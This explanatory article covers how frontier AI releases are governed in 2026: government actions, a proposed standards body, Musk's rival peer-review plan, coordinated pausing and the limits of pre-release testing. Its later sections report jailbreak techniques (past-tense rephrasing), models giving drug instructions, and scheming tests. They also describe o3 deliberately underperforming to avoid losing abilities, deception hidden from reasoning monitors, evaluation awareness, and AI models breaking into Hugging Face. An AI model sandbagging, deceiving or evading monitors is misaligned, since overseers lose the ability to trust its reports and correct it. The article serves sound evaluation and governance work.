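# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI releases: testing by rival developers, film-style ratings, and their limits

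## Who decides today whether an AI model is released

Under industry self-regulation of frontier AI releases, the companies building the most capable AI models write and apply their own rules for checking a model before outsiders can use it. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, suggested that rival companies test each other's models for a week or two before release. Another proposal that year would have a body classify AI products much as film boards classify films. In the United States, the decision to release a model still legally belongs to the company that built it, though the government pressured developers twice that summer.

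A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the threshold rises as models improve. In 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Their announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this definition excludes a model that only matches the current best, though such a model carries much the same risks.

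### From the end of training to release

When training ends, only the developer's own staff can use the model. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in software, would help someone make a pathogen, or deceives the people testing it. Depending on the results, the developer adds safeguards, such as further training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. Management then decides whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. The company can still withdraw a model that customers use through an app or a programming interface, but not one whose parameters it has published for download (an "open-weight" release).

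Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which precautions each level of risk requires. Each company writes its own framework and judges whether its models have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI, for example, has promised to halt development at its framework's "critical" tier until it has stronger controls. After two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and no outsider had the authority to decide. One of the two models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at release would have missed it.

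Outsiders see mostly what the company chooses to publish. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went line by line through a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that would legally require safety frameworks and transparency reports. She objected that the lab would write the framework, write the report and decide what to withhold as secret or proprietary, categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual audit would not fix this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. She suggested that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence. The criticism also applies to much current practice, since the major labs already write these documents themselves.

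Frontier developers work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Companies enter these agreements voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release.

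### Three arrangements on one scale

Most proposals for changing this differ in how much power they give the government. A useful way to compare them is by who could stop a release that the company wants to make.

Under pure self-regulation, the companies write the rules, pay for the checking and decide what happens to members that break the rules. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would work this way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to run it without government oversight, and nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

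Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body makes and enforces the rules while a government agency oversees it. The usual template is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Its pre-release reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of market access, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

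Under direct regulation, a public agency sets the requirements and can block a release itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day.

Some plans are harder to classify. OpenAI's June framework resembles direct regulation in that it would make an evaluation by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately proposed an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets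 as leverage.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to seek permission before releasing a model. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies maintain a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. Those partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

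The 30-day window runs before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come before any public release. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

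The order left the working rules to a voluntary framework that agencies had 60 days to design. In early August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details. Smaller labs objected, and critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that the government might be deciding who gets a head start. Open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). In mid-October Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

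By then the government had intervened twice by other means. In the second week of June it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, according to the Brennan Center (2026). To comply with the export controls, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 entirely, and access returned several weeks later. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials had concluded that GPT-5.6 showed capabilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

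Whether the system is voluntary is therefore in dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited the two interventions as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same view from the other side of politics. However, an analysis in Just Security held that the administration could not legally have created mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

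These positions can be reconciled. The order contains no licensing power, but the government may get a similar result by using export controls to cut off a model's foreign users and by asking a company to hold back. It has no public rule that would let developers know in advance when it will do this.

States have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force and carries penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that frontier companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and that the law empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The reasoning is that legislating early may entrench bad rules but waiting leaves the public exposed, so the law should first produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. On the scale above,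 SB 53 falls between self-regulation and direct regulation, because the state compels disclosure but companies decide most of their own safety practices and need no official's approval to release a model.

The European Union is closer to direct regulation, but developers there do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026).

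### The self-regulation proposals since July 2026

- **14 July:** Hassabis publishes the plan for a FINRA-style body, and Musk calls it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.
- **28 July:** More than 1,200 employees of leading labs ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary.
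- **Mid-September:** Amodei calls on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, and The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reveals that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body.
- **14 September:** Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has reportedly advised Trump against the idea, writes Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.
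- **15 September:** OpenAI confirms that it is working with the other two, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- **24 September:** The three companies plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
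- **29 September:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a voluntary accord at the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
- **Early December:** The White House's AI task force sets the first deadlines under that accord.
- **4 December:** The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announces a set of principles that came out of a meeting King Charles convened in September.

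The labs did not originally want a body of their own. As late as 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. The version with federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and the three companies went ahead without that oversight.

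The September accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has the most definite timetable of these efforts. The signatories are to launch internal safety teams and partner with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and to have internal controls and independent compliance committees in place by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, happens to a company that misses them. It is therefore unclear what "binding" means here. For now the accord belongs at the self-regulation end of the scale, even though the White House published it. It may still have legal effects. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments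 match what they tell Congress and regulators.

The Dumfries House Principles, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, state that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

### Too dangerous to release, or unsuitable for some users

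People use the word "safety" to mean both whether a model is too dangerous to release and whom its output is suitable for. Most of the measures above address the first question. The executive order deals with cyber capability. OpenAI's June framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and AI systems that speed up their own development. Khan observes that its definition of safety omits fraud, discrimination and consumer harms. Other proposals address both questions. In December Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, sent Congress a plan that would put children's safety and rules for major developers under a single AI regulator.

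The two questions need different checks. If a model can break into a hospital's network, the people at risk may never have used it, so a warning label for the buyer does not protect them. The useful responses are to hold the model back, limit who gets it or add safeguards. Someone has to choose among these before release, because an open-weight model cannot be recalled. Finding such a capability takes skilled testers with access to the model and enough time.

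Suitability becomes a question only after somebody has decided to release a model. It depends on the product as much as on the model, since one company can build a homework helper and another a romantic companion on the same model. A product may be suitable for an adult but not for a child, and a rating body can revise its decision later. Testing by rivals and the planned standards body mainly address danger, while film-style classification mainly addresses suitability. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other, because a model that writes nothing unfit for a twelve-year-old may still be very good at finding security holes in a bank's software.

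## How a testing window among rival developers would work

Musk has described his plan for rival review in two conversations, an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026 and a video appearance in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. In the interview he talked mostly about timing and about what should happen when a developer ignores a warning. At the summit he said more about the testing itself and about China.

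### From regular calls to a public warning

As a first step, Musk wants the leading companies to hold a call about safety and security "once every few weeks", according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is not a member. Members do not share unreleased models with one another, but the next step in Musk's plan would require them to.

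Before a release, the developer would give its competitors a week or two of access to the finished model. In September Musk specified that this access would be through a programming interface, according to 东方财富网's Chinese-language report *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026). A reviewer's software would send prompts to the model and receive its answers, while the model stayed on the developer's servers. The reviewer could see how the model behaves but could not copy its parameters or examine its inner workings.

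Each reviewer then runs a test harness, the software and tests that a developer uses for its own evaluations. Musk's examples were tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and whether it deliberately deceives people. The companies would share one harness according to *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026), but each would bring its own according to the Chinese reports.

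The second version fits Musk's reasoning better. According to *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, an edited Chinese transcript of the September talk published by 李, Musk worries about overfitting: a developer that keeps optimising for known tests may end up with a model that passes them but is no safer. Musk compares outside testers to proofreaders, who catch mistakes an author has stopped seeing. A single shared harness would allow the same overfitting, because every developer could train against it. Musk's proposal that companies open-source their safety tests so that more of them can join in has the same drawback.

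Musk described the arrangement as competitors "grading your homework and raising the alarm if they see concerns". A reviewer that finds a problem tells the developer first, so that the developer can fix it. If the developer doesn't, the reviewer can publicly declare the release unsafe. Musk expects the resulting threat of legal liability to make developers listen.

Musk told *The Economist* that the government should act only as a last resort, if a company had flagged a security issue and the developer was not working to address it. He doubts that an official who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" can judge whether a model should be released. According to *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋*, cnyes' condensed version of the interview, he would refer unresolved hazards to regulators in both China and the United States. It is unclear who would take the complaint in the United States. CAISI has no power to block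 a release, which leaves export controls and informal pressure. In September, Musk acknowledged that Congress might eventually create a regulator.

Musk said in July that the plan should start "immediately", and that even six months was a long time at the industry's current pace. Speed is probably the plan's main attraction, because the companies could begin without a new law, institution or treaty.

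### Who would take part, and how they responded

Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* (2026). He thinks China would probably agree.

Anthropic would probably need the US government's consent to share an unreleased model with Chinese developers, and it might not get it. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet the following week, but that experts considered a sweeping AI deal unlikely. Testing between companies requires much less agreement than a treaty, but the government has already been concerned about Chinese access to Anthropic's models. When it imposed export controls on them in June, it was worried about reports that suspected Chinese hackers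 had gained unauthorised access to one of them, Mythos, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). Under Musk's plan, Anthropic would voluntarily give Chinese developers access to its next model before its own customers had it.

Leaving the Chinese companies out is also a problem, because a purely American scheme would miss models like Kimi K3. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that this Chinese model reached frontier-level performance and that anyone can download and modify its weights. For such a model, the days before release are the last chance to act on what a tester finds.

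By 16 September none of xAI's rivals had agreed to the plan, StartupCafe reported. Amodei had separately proposed independent third-party evaluators, who would have no competing products. Altman expressed support for stronger safety measures in general, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said at the same summit that safety was primarily an engineering problem, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). The White House did not want broad new restrictions, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, thought the private sector should manage the risks. That position is compatible with Musk's plan and any other plan that doesn't require legislation.

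Musk's position has shifted a little. In July he and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, publicly endorsed Hassabis's federally supervised standards body, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. About a week later he told *The Economist* that competitors should do the reviewing and the government should mostly stay out. In September he reposted Amodei's essay on the risks of AI with the comment that Amodei was right, then clarified that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan for slowing down and regulating. These positions can be reconciled, since companies could start testing each other's models while they set up something more permanent. But the September White House accord, which xAI signed, relies on outside evaluators and so is closer to Amodei's idea than to Musk's.

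xAI's record may not help him persuade the others. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish alongside a new model, Fortune (2025) reported. The company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. One could also count this in the plan's favour, because with rival review several competitors would have tested Grok 4 whether or not xAI published anything.

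### What Musk left open

He has not defined which models would go through the window. According to Il Foglio's (2026) summary of the July interview, testing would take place before the launch of a "much more advanced model". Developers also release cheaper versions, specialised versions and small updates, and somebody would have to decide which of these count. The developer knows the most about its own model but has a commercial reason to call it a minor update. The executive order's benchmark for "covered frontier models" could not easily serve as the threshold, because it is classified and measures only cyber capability.

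Musk also hasn't explained what counts as failing. Suppose a reviewer sends a model 200 requests for help with a dangerous task, and the model gives useful help with three. One company's safety framework might accept that result as long as filters catch most such requests, while another company would refuse to release the model. Musk leaves the judgement to the reviewer, which is flexible, but a developer would not know in advance what standard its model had to meet, and seven reviewers could each apply a different one.

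The most important gap in Musk's plan is that nobody has the authority to extend the delay. If a reviewer finds a serious problem on day 13 and fixing it will take three weeks, the developer may still release the model on day 15 and put up with the criticism. Letting any single reviewer extend the window would give every competitor a veto over every release. A majority vote would avoid that, but competitors who vote to delay a product may be colluding under competition law. It is also unclear whether the repaired model would need a second window. A second window could extend the delay well beyond two weeks, but without one, nobody outside the company would have tested the version that customers get.

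### Coordinated pausing

Musk's plan would delay one model at a time. In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme in which one failed evaluation would also stop work at other companies. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or third parties evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
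3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related activities too.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety precautions.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would stop training and deploying the failed model and any similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should also stop doing the research. Because nobody can restrict access to a model that people have downloaded, participants would also have to give up releasing frontier models with open weights. The maker of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could not have joined on those terms.

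Suppose Company A's new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and Company B is training a model of about the same size on similar data. Under Musk's plan, A's rivals object and A delays its release or adds safeguards, but B keeps training its model. Under coordinated pausing, B pauses too, because a similar model may well develop the same ability.

In Musk's scheme, an objection slows down a competitor without harming B, so B has every reason to look hard for problems and perhaps to exaggerate them. In a coordinated pause, B's warning would halt its own work too, so B has less reason to raise a false alarm but also less reason to report a real danger. A coordinated pause therefore probably needs testers who aren't competitors. Alaga and Schuett mention that one developer could scrutinise another's work, but they note that a survey of experts found little support for this.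 The survey's 51 respondents did widely support testing itself, with 98% agreeing that labs should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and 93% that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

Coordinated pausing also applies earlier, during training, so it could at least address models still in internal testing. In September Musk cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for rival review, but a testing window just before release would not cover models at that stage.

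The two proposals share some gaps. Alaga and Schuett do not set the threshold for failure, which they call one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. It should be high enough that pauses are rare, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. They also do not say how alike two models must be to count as "similar", which would determine how much of the industry has to pause.

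"Coordinated Pausing" proposes more ways to enforce its scheme than Musk does for his. The scheme relies on goodwill by default, but the paper suggests adding whistleblower programmes, binding contracts, and an auditor with the right to read documents and interview staff. It describes four versions of the scheme: a voluntary pause under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests the models of several developers, and a legal requirement. Musk's plan is closest to the voluntary version, since its main sanction is publicity.

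### How much testing this would involve

Suppose eight developers take part, about the number Musk mentioned, and each releases six models a year. Six is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in July that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within the previous month.

Eight developers with six releases each make 48 testing windows a year. Each developer reviews the releases of the seven others, which comes to 42 reviews a year. If every window lasts 14 days, the 48 windows add up to 672 days, so on average about 1.8 of them are open at any time. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and above all on which releases count:

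| Assumptions | Windows a year | Reviews a year per developer | Windows open on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 developers, 6 releases each, 14 days | 48 | 42 | 1.8 |
| 8 developers, 6 releases each, 7 days | 48 | 42 | 0.9 |
| 8 developers, 2 releases each, 14 days | 16 | 14 | 0.6 |
| 12 developers, 6 releases each, 14 days | 72 | 66 | 2.8 |

In the first case, a team that spent the full two weeks on each review would need 84 weeks to finish one year's reviews. A developer would therefore need at least two permanent teams to test its rivals' models, on top of the people who test its own. A company the size of Google could easily manage this, but a smaller lab might have to take its best evaluators off its own models, which would make safety worse overall.

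The workload would also sometimes be well above average. If releases fell at random through the year, a developer would have four or more rival models to test at once about 8% of the time, or roughly 29 days a year. The peaks would probably be worse in practice because companies tend to respond to rivals' launches with their own, which would leave reviewers most rushed when competition was most intense.

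The total number of reviews also grows faster than the number of developers. Eight developers would carry out 336 reviews a year, and twelve would carry out 792. With eight developers, assigning only three reviewers to each model would cut each developer's share from 42 reviews a year to 18. But then only three outside harnesses would test each model instead of seven, which would reduce the variety of tests that the window is largely meant to provide. Limiting the window to major releases looks like a better way to reduce the work, provided the companies can agree on what a major release is.

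### What the delay costs

A 14-day testing window would delay each model's release to customers by two weeks. For a developer that releases six models a year, or one about every 61 days, that is nearly a quarter of the gap between releases. The developer would lose less than this fraction suggests, because the previous model stays on sale during the window and the developer forgoes only the extra money the new one would have earned. It can also use the new model internally during the window, for instance to write code or do research.

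How much a testing window hurts a company's competitive position depends on which of its rivals also wait. Suppose Company A finishes a model ten days before Company B finishes a comparable one. If both observe a 14-day window, A still reaches the market ten days ahead. If B stays outside the scheme and releases immediately, it beats A by four days. The window would matter little to a developer with a lead of several months, but it could erase a lead of a week or two over a company that had not joined. This gives Musk another reason to want the Chinese companies to take part.

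Developers could shorten the delay by running checks in parallel. If rivals tested a model during the government's 30-day window under the executive order, their review might add no time, whereas running the two periods one after the other would bring the wait to 44 days. But with parallel testing, the developer may change the model in response to one group's findings while the other group is still testing the old version.

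### What a rival could learn or copy

At the summit, the interviewer asked Musk whether companies might use the tests to take each other's innovations. According to 李's transcript, Musk answered that a test harness records everything it does, so an attempt at theft or distillation should be easy to spot in the logs. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the cost of developing them.

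A rival could use its testing access to collect training data for its own model. The developer could probably spot a crude attempt in its logs, such as millions of prompts on subjects unrelated to safety. A careful attempt would be harder to spot because real safety tests can produce the same data. For example, to find out whether a model can break into a network, a reviewer has to give it many difficult programming tasks and record how it solves them. The developer could cap the number of prompts, but that would also limit how thoroughly an honest reviewer can test.

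Other kinds of information can leak without leaving a trace in a log. A competitor would learn from a few days of ordinary testing that the model exists, roughly when it will launch, and what its strengths and weaknesses are. It could then bring forward its own release, cut its prices or redirect its research. Asking the reviewing staff to keep this confidential would help only if they worked separately from colleagues who build and sell models, and at a small lab these may be the same people.

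How much a developer loses by giving rivals early access depends on how it plans to release the model. If it plans a general release, rivals will soon be able to buy access anyway, so the window gives them a head start of two weeks at most. If the model is open-weight, they will soon have the parameters too. The developer loses much more if it means to keep the model restricted, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws. Reviewers would then have access they could not otherwise get, and each would hold login details that an intruder could steal.

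The company furthest ahead has the most to lose from letting rivals test its models. In July Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and wrote that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. By that account, xAI's engineers would have had more to learn from Anthropic's models than Anthropic's from Grok. This imbalance may help explain why the leading labs did not rush to accept his plan, though it does not show that he proposed it to gain that advantage.

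The developer under review would also learn about its reviewers. When a reviewer runs its tests through a rival's interface, the rival can read the prompts and learn which dangers the reviewer tests for and how. It could then train its next model to do well on those particular tests. Reviewers might respond by holding back their best tests, which would weaken the review.

A neutral organisation could reduce the leakage in both directions. Each company would give its harness to the organisation, which would run all of them against the new model on secure computers. The reviewers would receive only scores and a description of any serious problem. The single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version could do this job. However, the reviewers could no longer follow up a strange answer with a new question.

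## What outside testers can find before release

In June and July 2025, the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Customers could already use all six models, so the exercise is evidence about how well rivals can test, but not about whether a company would delay a release because of what a rival found.

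### The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through a public API, the kind of access Musk has in mind. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests.

The Claude models did best at keeping to their instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. Claude did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each one in about 20 ways. Claude was most vulnerable to a very simple disguise, putting the question in the past tense. Both Claude models would list the tactics that had worked for promoting racism "in the past". The same trick worked on o4-mini when the question was how restaurant owners used to fool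 health inspectors.

OpenAI also asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of these questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more things up.

The last group of tests were for scheming. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had designed 13 simulated jobs that tempted a model to misbehave and then lie about it. One was an impossible programming task, used to see if the model would falsely report success. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more, and the two companies' models performed almost the same overall.

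Anthropic tested for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

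Each company published results in which a competitor's model beat its own. This is mild evidence that rivals can report honestly, though neither company had a launch that depended on the results.

### What the two companies learned

Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew about its own models. OpenAI had found internally that its reasoning models were more robust than its others, and it was already working on most of the weaknesses that Anthropic identified. The tests mainly added coverage of situations that OpenAI did not usually prioritise, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

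The past-tense weakness and the high refusal rate were specific problems Anthropic could fix, although it may have already known about them. OpenAI also noticed a difference in how the models reasoned. When o3 was about to lie, it typically wrote so in its reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception in its reasoning.

The exercise also exposed a flaw in OpenAI's tests. The automated grader that scored answers to jailbreak attempts gave Claude lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers themselves and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding a prejudice against certain tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully. The grader made such mistakes with every model,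 but more often with Claude.

A developer's test harness may work best on its own models, so a competitor that was short of time and trusted its grader could raise a false alarm in good faith. A competitor could also miss real problems. OpenAI had developed nearly all of the scheming tests against its own smaller models, so the tests could have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

The conditions were also easier than they would be in a testing window. The companies tested over two months and published on 27 August, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5. None of the four groups of tests in OpenAI's report measured whether a model could break into a network or help design a pathogen, the abilities most likely to justify holding back a release.

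It is unclear whether the two companies have formally repeated the exercise, but Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models on its own. In summer 2026 it ran simulations to look for harmful behaviour by AI agents, using models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Anyone can do this kind of testing once a model is public, so a testing window is worthwhile only if it gives reviewers earlier or deeper access than the public.

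### What a tester needs

Outside testers first need enough time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought the models could score higher with more "elicitation", which means trying out prompts and tools until a model performs as well as it can. Hurried testers therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, and for dangerous capabilities, underestimating is worse than overestimating.

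Rare behaviour also takes many attempts to find. If a model sabotages its work once in every thousand runs of a task, a tester who runs the task 100 times, as OpenAI did with its scheming tests, has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With 3,000 runs the chance rises to about 95%, but a long task may take hours per run, and somebody has to check the results.

Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. Otherwise they mostly measure how well the filters work and learn little about what a user could do after getting around them. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version for METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

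OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. An example from the 2025 exercise shows why this matters. OpenAI led o3 to believe that a high score on a test would cause it to lose some of its abilities. In its reasoning, o3 decided to stay at 50% and chose which questions to get wrong. A tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that o3 could not answer those questions correctly.

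The fourth requirement is information about how the developer trained the model. Suppose the developer finds that a model lies in certain tests, and trains it until it stops. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid lying in situations that look like those tests. Its test answers could be the same in both cases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. To answer it, an outsider has to look at training records and earlier versions of the model, and talk to the people who made the training decisions.

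One or two weeks of interface access would provide little of this. Musk's plan does not specify whether reviewers would get a version without safeguards or the raw reasoning. A developer could supply both through the interface but would have good reason to refuse a competitor, because raw reasoning is valuable training material. Training records would be even more sensitive.

Testing a finished model also cannot reveal some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. It adds that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo cites the Hugging Face break-in as a case that tests on the final version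 could not have caught.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research counts this "evaluation awareness" among the main reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its joint research with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. In the case of o3's deliberate mistakes, the prompt stated openly that it was a test. The problem is harder when a model infers this from small clues, such as an implausible company name or a slightly too convenient opportunity to misbehave.

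Good results are therefore ambiguous. If a new model schemes less than the last one, it may be better aligned or better at spotting tests. Testers can investigate by comparing it with its checkpoints, which are copies saved at earlier points in training. Apollo Research did this for the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. According to the summary in Apollo's *Scheming research*, it tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with the model's own pre-release checkpoints. If bad behaviour disappears between two checkpoints while the model starts mentioning tests in its reasoning, the improvement is suspect. A rival with access only to the finished model could not make this comparison.

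Records of real work are another remedy, since they show what the model did when it wasn't being tested. Before release, only the developer has these records, from the weeks or months its staff have spent using the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leading labs promised outsiders much more than interface access. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Later that month *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommended that assessments run continuously and evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

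Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

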